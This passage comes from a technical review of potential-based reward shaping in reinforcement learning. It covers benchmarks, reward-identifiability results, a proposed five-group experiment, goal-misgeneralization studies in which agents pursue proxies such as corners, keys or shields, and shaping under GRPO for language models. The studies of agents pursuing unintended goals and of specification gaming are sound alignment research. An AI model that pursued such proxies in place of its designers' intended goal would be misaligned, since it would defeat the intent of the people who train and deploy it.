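*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and potential-based rewards on a simulated two-legged robot that learned to run and turn on command. Every group of robots received the same basic rewards, mainly for following the commands, with penalties for falling and for jerky or strenuous movements. One group received only these. A second also received direct rewards for keeping the body upright, holding it 0.60 metres above the ground, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. A third instead received potential-based rewards built from the same three measures, in addition to the basic rewards. Jeon and colleagues trained each group ten times with PPO.

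Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Its main advantage was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no shaping. It also worked well when Jeon and colleagues made individual bonuses ten times weaker or ten times stronger. With strong direct rewards, the robots ran worse because they held the rewarded posture.

Other work on walking robots has had more mixed results. In *MAPL* (2026), a method that learns rewards from several criteria at once did much worse on four tasks without the potential-based form. But adding the same form to two competing methods often made their training unstable or caused it to level off early. *MAPL* attributes this to the rewards in those methods already being poor.

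In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the robots with a direct reward ran at an average body height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. Those with the potential ran at 0.639 metres, so they didn't maintain the target height at the expense of running.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these robots, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the bonus. They did this because training was unstable with it, but the agents still used a discount factor of 0.99. The mismatch adds a reward on each step of 0.01 times the potential of the new state. For height, this extra reward is at most 0.01 per step, compared with up to 2 per step for the robots with a direct reward. It could have changed the best policy, but probably not by much.

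Robots trained without shaping also tended to run with their legs turned inward, which both kinds of shaping prevented. Jeon and colleagues think this gait made the robots more stable sideways early in training, when it helped them avoid falling. The robots kept the gait after they had learned to run, although it seemed to make fast turns harder and they often fell while turning.

If Jeon and colleagues are right about the cause, a habit that helped early in training persisted after it stopped being useful, and potential-based shaping prevented that habit from forming. A shard theorist would expect something close to this. But the leftover reward also slightly favours straight legs, so the early training history may not be the only cause. Robots with different gaits could also still be pursuing the same goal, since a gait is a way of carrying out the command to run.

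## What comparison would show that shaping changed an agent's values?

Learning speed, success rates and gaits are poor evidence about what an agent pursues. Inferring the agent's reward from its behaviour and comparing it with the task reward would be more direct, but this can't show whether potential-based shaping changed the agent's values, because the same behaviour is consistent with both a reward and its shaped version.

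### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Usually many reward functions fit. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones remain possible even with unlimited data. Optimal behaviour in a known environment is consistent with any change of reward that keeps the same actions optimal, which always includes potential-based shaping.

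Skalse and colleagues also considered agents that choose better actions more often but not always, with probabilities that depend on each action's advantage. How often these agents make mistakes depends on how much worse one action is than another, which narrows down the reward but doesn't distinguish it from its shaped version. In the two-route example, the long route is 0.09 worse than the short one with or without the bonus, so an agent that applies a softmax rule to ten times the advantages takes the long route 29% of the time under both rewards.

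*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a similar result for its own method. Adding a potential changes the score of every action in a state by the same amount, so the reward fits the data just as well. The method picks one of the rewards that fit by applying a normalization rule, so any potential in the chosen reward comes from that rule and is not evidence about the agent.

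Observing the agent in other environments removes some ambiguities. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y, so an observer can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. In an environment where the action always leads to X, the first gives 1 and the second gives 2, so the agent's behaviour can differ. But the invariance theorem implies that no change of environment will distinguish a reward from its shaped version if the discount factors match.

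*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws on Amin and Singh's distinction between rewards that no behaviour could tell apart and rewards that the behaviour seen so far hasn't told apart. "Reach the goal" and "reach the landmark" are of the second kind, so a test has to move the landmark to show which one the agent learned.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a difference between a user's preferences and an agent's reward that only a new situation reveals. The user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent's reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

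### Distances that ignore shaping

Researchers also compare reward functions directly, using a numerical distance. Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC, which first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E means an average over a random action A and two random states, S and S′, drawn independently from the same distribution. EPIC then measures how closely the two standard forms correlate. The distance ranges from 0, for perfect positive correlation, to 1, for perfect negative correlation.

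Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. Inside the average, the term that starts from s′ subtracts γΦ(s′) and the term that starts from s adds Φ(s), which cancels the shaping. The average potentials also cancel, so the standard form is the same with and without shaping, and the distance between the two rewards is zero.

Later measures also treat shaped rewards as equivalent. They include the one in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which accounts for which transitions are possible, and the one in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). Jenner and colleagues choose the shaped version of a reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain that distances should ignore shaping because two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, a positive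 scale factor, and changes like the one between X and Y that don't affect each action's average reward.

These distances are meant to show how much could go wrong if an agent optimized one reward instead of another. For that purpose, the distance between the task reward and its shaped version is correctly zero. But the calculation doesn't involve a trained agent, so the distance is zero whatever training produces. It is therefore no evidence that agents trained with and without shaping have the same values.

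A distance between reward functions could still show that an agent values a landmark for its own sake. A lasting reward for being at the landmark, with nothing subtracted when the agent leaves, isn't a shaping term and generally has a positive distance from the task reward. But to infer such a reward, a researcher would first need to see the agent choose between the landmark and the goal.

### A test with five groups

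The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. Each training map has two rooms joined by a single gap under a red arch. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a green tile in the other. The gap, tile, obstacles and starting point move from map to map, so the agent can't memorize a route, but every successful trip passes under the arch.

In the test maps, the agent starts midway between the arch and the tile, eight steps from each. Going to the arch first delays the tile by 16 steps, which reduces the agent's discounted reward by about 15% when γ is 0.99. Both objects are in view, because an agent that couldn't see the tile might sensibly go to the arch to look for it. The two objects swap sides at random, and no agent learns from the test maps.

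The potential is 1 under the arch, falls with walking distance on both sides, and is 0 when the episode ends. The five groups are:

- **Unshaped agents** receive only the task reward. They may seek the arch too, because it is always on the way to the tile and their critic learns to value getting there.
- **Shaped agents** also receive the potential-based bonus. The difference between them and the unshaped agents is the whole effect of shaping, whatever its cause.
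- **Offset-critic agents** receive only the task reward, but the program adds Φ(s) to their critic's output. They get the same updates as shaped agents without ever receiving a bonus, so this group separates the effect of rewards from the effect of updates.
- **Kept-bonus agents** receive a bonus each time they get closer to the arch than before in that episode, and never have to give it back. This bonus isn't potential-based. The group shows whether the test can detect a landmark value when training gives an agent a lasting payment for approaching the landmark.
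- **Shared-experience agents** learn from the steps that shaped agents took, with the bonus removed from the rewards. They show whether visiting the arch earlier and more often is enough to make an agent seek it.

The offset-critic group depends on the exact match described earlier, so the program must not normalize rewards, and each offset-critic agent needs the same starting weights and random numbers as a shaped agent.

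An agent gets the kept bonus only when it comes closer to the goal than it has before, because a bonus for every step closer would probably lead agents to loop, as it did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes.

The shared-experience group is the hardest to run. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One agent played, while the other learned from the same data in the same order. The passive agent usually ended up playing much worse. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Even a passive agent that started as a copy of a trained one soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

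Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that the active agent rarely takes. The data seldom show the results of those actions, so the passive network's mistaken estimates go uncorrected. Taking 10% to 20% of the data from the passive agent's own play helped a great deal, and taking half removed the gap. A shared-experience agent should therefore get half its data from a shaped agent and half from its own play. The fair comparison is an unshaped agent that gets half its data from another unshaped agent.

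This also limits the choice of algorithm. PPO assumes that the agent recently chose the actions it learns from. DQN can use another agent's data, but Turner has limited the shard argument about reward to policy-gradient methods. An actor-critic method that corrects for the difference between the two agents' choices would meet both requirements.

### Matching the groups on training success

An agent that can't find the tile during training may miss it in testing for the same reason. Before testing, each agent should therefore train until it reaches the tile on, say, 95% of new training maps.

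Groups that learn at different speeds will then have had different amounts of training. A second comparison after an equal number of steps would show whether this matters.

Matching can also bias the comparison. Some shaped agents may never learn the task, and the bonus may have affected these agents most, so excluding them could hide part of its effect. The results should include the number of failures in each group and an analysis that includes every agent.

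### What each view predicts

An agent counts as landmark-seeking if it goes to the arch first on at least three-quarters of the test maps. The table compares the share of such agents in each group with the share among unshaped agents.

| View | Shaped | Offset critic | Kept bonus | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue the return they were trained to maximize | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
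| Every reward received strengthens a value | Higher | Same | Higher | Same |
| Updates build values | Higher | Higher | Higher | Between unshaped and shaped |
| Familiarity with the arch is enough | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| The easiest cue for the network wins | Same | Same | Same | Same |

If agents pursue the return they were trained to maximize, shaped agents have no reason to visit the arch, because the bonus cancels and the detour delays reaching the tile. Kept-bonus agents do have a reason, because their bonus for visiting the arch does not cancel.

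The matched updates already rule out the view that every reward strengthens a value. If the shaped and offset-critic agents behave differently, a programming error is the most likely explanation.

The only version of the shard prediction that this argument doesn't rule out is the view that updates build values. Its prediction is least certain for shared-experience agents, because an agent's experience also affects its updates. If their results were close to the shaped group's, that would suggest that shaping works mainly by changing where agents go, while results close to the unshaped group's would suggest that the bonus's effect on the updates matters more.

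If agents learn to seek whichever cue is easiest, nearly all of them or nearly none could seek the arch, with or without shaping. If 95% of unshaped agents already seek it, shaping can't raise that share much. A pilot study could avoid this problem by adjusting how conspicuous the arch is until about a fifth of unshaped agents seek it.

### How many agents the test needs

Suppose that 20% of unshaped agents and 50% of shaped agents are landmark-seeking. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

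n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

agents, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. With p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.5 and p̄ = 0.35, this is (1.322 + 0.539)² ÷ 0.09 = 38.5, so each group needs 39 agents, or 195 in all. That is feasible in small mazes, where Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160.

But there were only ten agents per condition. By the same formula, a comparison with ten agents per group would detect a difference between 20% and 50% only about 28% of the time, though it would be enough to tell 20% from 80%.

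These figures are numbers of trained agents, not test episodes. Testing one agent on a thousand maps measures that agent precisely, but the agent still comes from a single training run.

Comparing four groups with the unshaped one, and dividing the 5% significance level equally among the comparisons, raises the number of agents needed per group from 39 to 55. If 30% of runs fail, 56 agents per group have to start for 39 to finish. Shard theory doesn't predict how large the effect should be, and detecting a difference as small as 20% versus 30% would take 294 agents per group. For the offset-critic group, a few matched pairs are enough to check that the networks are the same.

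Finding no difference would not rule out an effect of shaping. If 20% of the agents in each of two groups of 39 were landmark-seeking, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −18 to +18 percentage points.

### What could pass for changed values

The test maps look different from the training maps, so an agent may wander under the arch only because it is confused. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on video-game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent still collected it on 59.13% of levels, but a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it on 55.50%, so much of the agent's success may have been accidental. The arch test needs a similar baseline, such as how often each agent crosses the same spot when the arch is invisible. It also needs maps with only the tile, to check that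 the agent can still reach it.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal check, which compares how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square with how likely it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid, the method estimated the probability of goal pursuit at above 0.999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

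Reading the critic's values would be easier than watching the agent, but it is unreliable. In one of Langosco and colleagues' tests, the critic's values were highest just before a wall, yet the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Shaping makes the critic even harder to interpret, because shaping lowers the correct values around the arch regardless of what the agent is aiming for.

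If a test map had two equally short routes to the tile, one of them under the arch, a shaped agent might take the arch route out of habit while still heading for the tile. A visit to the arch is therefore evidence of changed values only when it requires a detour. Varying the length of the detour would show how much delay the agent accepts, and blocking its usual path to the arch would show whether it looks for another way there.

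A test run before training is complete can detect a preference that won't last. In the earlier tower example, a test after 20 trips would have found a strong pull towards the tower, but later training overcame it. Researchers should therefore repeat the arch test as training continues, well after success has levelled off. They could also add Φ to the shaped critic's estimates and compare the result with an accurate value function for the same policy under the task reward. If the two still differ by more than a constant, part of the bonus may still be affecting the updates, and the agent's preference may not have settled.

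## What do experiments beyond the training distribution show?

A brief search found no published experiment that trained agents with and without potential-based shaping and then tested them where following the shaping cue no longer leads to the goal. A few studies come close to this design. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that varied the environment, the training history or the random seed, using agents that never received a shaping bonus.

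### The closest experiments to a direct test

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, trained agents to control a robot arm and to find a goal in 3D mazes. One group received a reward only for reaching the goal. A second group also received a potential-based bonus throughout training, whose potential rose as the distance to the goal fell. A third group received the bonus only in the later part of training, and a fourth only in the earlier part. Some of the test mazes had wall textures the agents had never seen.

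The agents that received the bonus late had the highest success rates and needed the least experience. Park and colleagues also found that slight changes to the weights raised training loss least in these agents' networks. Many researchers take this as a sign that a network will cope well with new situations. The timing of a policy-invariant bonus therefore affected the trained networks.

But this potential is highest at the goal. An agent that seeks high potential and an agent that seeks the goal will walk to the same spot however the walls are arranged, so success in the new mazes doesn't show which one an agent seeks. It would be especially interesting to test the fourth group with a potential that peaks elsewhere, to see whether the reverse push that follows the end of a bonus has a lasting effect.

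Two of the experiments on learning speed trained groups of agents that would suit a test beyond the training distribution, but did not run one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar have made their code and settings public, so another researcher could retrain their agents and then put the goal in plain view on the near side of the barrier. An agent that walked past it and through the gap would be pursuing something other than the goal, perhaps the gap or the far corner. Wong and Campajola also have matched pairs of agents, but tested them only on the market game they trained on. Shaping reduced the average trading error in that game by 1.76, with a 95% interval from −4.50 to 8.02.

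Some researchers rely on the theorem for a claim that would need to be tested. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) used potential-based shaping to train a cleaning agent on a 5-by-5 grid, because only four of the 25 squares ever affect the reward. It cites the theorem to rule out shaping itself creating a new gap between the reward and the designer's real goal. The theorem does rule this out for optimal policies, but not necessarily for what a trained network pursues.

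Comparisons of dense and sparse rewards are a little easier to find. A dense reward gives feedback on most steps, and a sparse one only on success. *SA-VLA* (2026) fine-tuned a robot controller that works from camera images and written instructions, and tested it on scenes with changed layouts. Dense rewards for spatial progress made training faster and steadier than a reward for success alone. The paper attributes this to frequent feedback keeping the controller from picking up incidental behaviours while it explores. If so, extra rewards could make an agent's behaviour in new situations more faithful to the task. But the experiment measured the controller's success rather than its preferences, and it concerns dense rewards in general, which need not cancel out over an episode as potential-based ones do.

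*Exploring Exploration* (2020) proposes an experiment in which children and artificial agents first explore a maze with no goal, with a goal, or with a goal and a dense trail of small rewards leading to it. In the last phase, the experimenters block the path that the trail marked. The paper predicts that those who had the trail will then take longer to find the goal, and that some artificial agents may never find it. Even that result would be hard to interpret as a change of values, because an agent stuck at the blocked path might still be looking for the goal and not know another way to reach it.

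### Landmarks that nobody rewarded

Experiments on goal misgeneralization keep the reward the same and change the environment after training. They show what agents learn to pursue without shaping, which is the baseline for judging a shaped agent.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on several video games. In CoinRun, a coin worth 10 was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. The critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. In a maze where cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

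Another of their games is more relevant to shaping because it contains a step toward the goal. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

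This agent never received a reward for picking up a key. But a critic that has learned that keys lead to chests should produce a positive error at each key, as with the tower on the short route. A designer shaping this task might well base the potential on the number of keys held, so the agent would gain a bonus for each key and lose it when it opens a chest. The unshaped agent already collects too many keys, so the bonus might only make the habit appear sooner.

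Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests. Shaping also provides more frequent feedback, so an agent could learn to pursue a landmark with a shaping bonus for a similar reason. Their experiment can't show whether the bonus would make the landmark more attractive than it already is.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with shields. In its Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, and shields protect it from the monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after all the monsters were gone. Once the monsters were gone, agents that had trained on longer episodes, and so had experienced a world without monsters, collected shields at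 about the same rate as an agent that moves at random.

The first agent had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so its rewards were enough to distinguish the two. It still learned to seek shields, because doing so worked well throughout training. Both results count against the idea that an agent comes to value exactly what brought it reward. They also mean that if a shaped agent pursued a landmark, this would be weak evidence about shaping unless unshaped agents pursued the landmark less.

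In CoinRun, the agent's policy and critic learned different proxies for the coin, and the policy ran past the spot that the critic rated most highly. Shaping affects the policy largely through errors that the critic helps to compute, so even a lasting change in the critic's estimates near a landmark doesn't necessarily produce a policy that seeks that landmark.

### Two goals in one network

An agent may also pursue both the goal and the landmark, depending on the situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, mainly examined in detail what one of the cheese-seeking networks had learned. The cheese had always been in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner during training. They did not vary the reward or the training.

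The researchers assembled about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, affected the choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

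This fits shard theory. However, the distances left many of the choices unexplained, and a network that always sought the cheese but often failed to detect it from far away might behave much the same way.

Mini and colleagues therefore looked inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers were wherever the cheese was. The researchers replaced the contents of these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably, so the 11 channels can't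 be the whole mechanism.

If shaping changes what agents pursue, its effect may therefore be a matter of degree. A shaped agent might go for a landmark from ten squares away, and an unshaped one only from five. The proposed five-group test would miss some of these changes because it counts only agents that go for the landmark on three-quarters of the maps. If shaping raised every agent's rate from 20% of maps to 50%, the count would stay at zero. The test should also report each agent's rate and vary the distance to the landmark.

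Researchers could use the same replacement method to compare shaped and unshaped networks. They would look for channels that track the arch, then use them to change the arch's apparent position on maps where the agent has no need to pass under it. A larger effect on the shaped agents' moves would be evidence that the arch has more influence on them. Finding such channels would not be enough, since knowing where the arch is helps any agent that has to get through the gap.

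### How often a landmark has to mislead

Training can correct an agent that pursues a landmark instead of the goal only if doing so sometimes lowers its return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens too rarely to guarantee a correction. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that pursuing the landmark lowers the return in a share α of training levels. The agent loses at most 1 in each of those levels and can get the best possible return in all the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never reaches the optimum exactly. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce an agent that pursues the landmark.

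The same argument applies to shaped agents, because shaping doesn't change how much reward an agent loses by detouring to a landmark. In the five-group test maps, an agent that goes to the arch first loses about 15% of the reward. If one training map in a hundred were like that, and the arch were on the way in the others, an agent that always went to the arch would lose about 0.15% of its reward on average. Training would then do little to undo any attraction to the arch that the bonus had created early on.

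Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the argument in three simple maze games, varying the share of levels that separate the true goal from its proxy from 0.001% to 10%, and also trying 0% and 100%. The reward for the true goal stayed the same. In one game the cheese was usually in a corner, and agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests. In the third game the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to make agents go for the cheese. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun.

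These thresholds depend on the details of each game. In the dish game, the researchers had repeated the dish's position in six of the network's input channels to encourage the agents to rely on it. Much longer training made these agents only slightly more robust. Nobody has measured whether shaping moves the threshold. Measuring this would be useful because a bonus for approaching the dish might raise the share of separating levels that agents need from 1% to 2% or 5%.

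The paper mainly proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often and the agent learns from them. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of levels, and some versions worked with even fewer. The most flexible version, when given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three games at every nonzero percentage the researchers tried.

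The method was less reliable when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past results. In the game with keys and chests, the most flexible version then did worse than drawing levels at random. Agents seldom achieve a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much return they were missing. It also can't emphasize levels that never occur, so when the mix contained no separating levels, it worked only if it could edit levels in ways that created some.

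Shaping should not interfere with this method. It lowers the agent's return and the best possible return by the same amount, so the regret stays the same as long as episodes end properly. A preference for a landmark would produce the same regret whether it came from shaping, the layout of the training levels or chance. This is an inference from the algebra, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't train any shaped agents, but it suggests that the method could correct such a preference even when we don't know whether shaping caused it.

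### What the random seed decides

When two goals call for the same behaviour in every training level, which one an agent learns can depend on chance. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a smaller maze with over 1,000 agents. Within each group, they kept the reward, network and algorithm the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on an invisible one about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as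 a full preference.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. This seems to be because the network receives images as separate red, green and blue layers. Yellow appears in both the red and green layers, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either.

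A second group of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, split roughly evenly when given a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. Their choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent choice between colour and shape largely reflected which layer an agent happened to use.

Comparing one shaped agent with one unshaped agent would show almost nothing. If half of all agents prefer green and half prefer red, two agents trained the same way will disagree half the time. Giving both agents the same seed may not solve the problem, since in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, the seeds that failed were mostly different when the potential changed.

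Large groups are practical in a maze this simple. Each training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so the 195 agents in the five-group test would need about 130 hours of computing if their runs took as long. But even groups of 39 would miss rare cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A group of 39 would include an agent that unusual only about 7% of the time. If shaping made such agents three times as common, the five-group test would almost certainly not detect the increase.

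The even split between red and green also suggests that this maze is a good place to look for an effect of shaping. The reward there favours neither layer, so a small shaping bonus early in training might settle the choice. In the first 100 runs, something other than the reward already favoured one outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think it was the uneven colours of the background textures. A shaping bonus would have had to overcome that tendency to make a visible difference.

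### Whether early goals persist

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the order and content of training. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1. Twelve agents trained on a single object. In a second stage, the researchers trained copies of each agent on one of eight objects, which added 96 agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. Another 190 training pipelines, some with distracting objects present, brought the total to 298 agents.

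Each test maze contained two objects, and the test recorded which one the agent reached first. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training had specified how to choose between the objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

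The first stage of training had a lasting effect. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. To check that this was general, the researchers compared agents whose first goal had a certain colour or shape with agents whose training was the same except that another colour or shape replaced it. Features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher for agents that had trained on them than for agents that never had.

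This is the best evidence here that an agent's training history can affect what it later pursues, even after millions of steps with a different goal. It supports part of the shard account, but the first stage differed from potential-based shaping because the agents kept the full reward for reaching the first object, so doing so was the optimal policy at the time. A potential-based bonus cancels out, and its effect on the updates usually fades. The experiment shows that early goals can persist, but it provides little evidence on whether a potential-based bonus is strong enough to create one.

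The second stage also did little to train away the agents' earlier preference. In the pipelines without distracting objects, the first object was no longer in the maze, so an agent that still preferred it lost no reward. Heading for a landmark on the best route likewise never loses the agent any reward, whereas stepping into lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes forfeited the task reward.

Potential-based shaping mainly changes when an agent receives its rewards, so the order of training is more relevant here. Brown and Young found clear effects of order when the two goals shared a colour or shape. For example, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the second goal instead of the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

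Across all the agents, what they had trained on mattered much more than the order of the training stages. A simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training pipeline identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the clear-cut cases. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 87.1%, and one that used only the last stage scored 77.3%. This is some evidence against a large effect of potential-based shaping, although swapping two long stages of training is very different from moving rewards around within an episode.

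Each pipeline used only one random seed, which is a weakness given how much Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed by seed alone. The averages over many pipelines partly make up for this, but the individual cases, including the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds, could partly be luck. All the agents also used the same kind of network and the same algorithm, PPO.

Another result suggests how shaping might have a lasting effect even though its bonuses cancel. When both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left its preference for the new feature much weaker than it would otherwise have been. An agent that could already find the new object by its familiar colour learned less about its shape. Something similar could happen to the robot in the lobby. If an early bonus taught it to follow the green carpet, it would reach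 the kitchen on every trip and have little need to learn what a kitchen looks like. It would then still follow the carpet even if the bonus disappeared from the updates entirely. An experimenter could test this by varying how long the bonus lasts and then moving the carpet.

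## Do these results carry over to language models?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and its actions are the words or commands it produces next. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer, so designers have the same reason to reward progress as Randløv and Alstrøm had with the bicycle. But many current training methods for language models sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, instead of using a critic.

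### A case where shaping has no effect at all

One widely used method of this kind is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). As Kim and Yun (2026) set out in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, it gives every word of answer i the same advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R),

where Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group.

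The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose Rᵢ is the undiscounted total of an answer's rewards. With γ = 1, the designer adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step and sets the potential to zero when the answer ends. The bonuses for any answer then telescope to −Φ(prompt). All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping lowers every Rᵢ, and therefore the group mean, by Φ(prompt). The standard deviation doesn't change, so neither do the advantages.

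For example, a model answers a maths problem four times, each time in two steps, first setting up the problem and then calculating. The potential is another model's estimate of the chance of success, which is 0.4 for the prompt.

| Answer | Potential after step 1 | Bonus, step 1 | Bonus, step 2 | Task reward | Shaped total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.5 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | +1 |
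| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | +1 |
| C | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

The shaped totals have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Removing the bonus raises the mean to 0.5 but doesn't change the standard deviation or the advantages.

For the policy-gradient learners without a critic discussed earlier, shaping acted as a baseline, which changes individual updates but not their average. Here, subtracting the group average removes that baseline, so individual updates don't change either. As with matched critics, shaping then can't affect the model's values, but it can't speed up learning either.

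The program must compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, because different prompts can have different potentials. The γ in the bonus also has to be 1, to match the undiscounted total. If γ were 0.99, each intermediate state would subtract 1% of its potential from the answer's total, so if the potentials were positive, long answers would tend to lose more than short ones.

### What breaks the cancellation

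If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, shaping can reward wrong answers. Suppose all four answers are wrong. The task rewards are all 0, so without shaping they produce no update. But if the answers end with potentials of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two have positive advantages and the last two negative ones, so training makes the model more likely to write wrong answers that look promising.

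Assigning credit step by step prevents the cancellation even when the final potential is zero. Suppose the program compares each step's reward with the group's average for that step. In the table's example, the first steps of A, B, C and D then get credits of +0.4, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.4, whereas without shaping all four would get 0. Training therefore encourages the first half of C, which leads to a wrong answer, and discourages the first half of B, which leads to a right one. The second steps get credits of +0.1, +0.8, −0.8 and −0.1. Each answer's two credits still add up to +0.5 or −0.5, as they would without shaping, but shaping changes how that total is divided among the words, much as in the tower example.

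The damage is smaller if the program credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. The first steps then get the same credit as without shaping. The second steps do not, but the difference depends only on where each answer stood before its second step, so it again acts as a baseline and leaves the average update alone. (Dividing by the standard deviation would spoil this slightly.)

### Progress rewards in three recent systems

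Three papers from 2026 use potential differences to train language models, all of them small open ones with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters.

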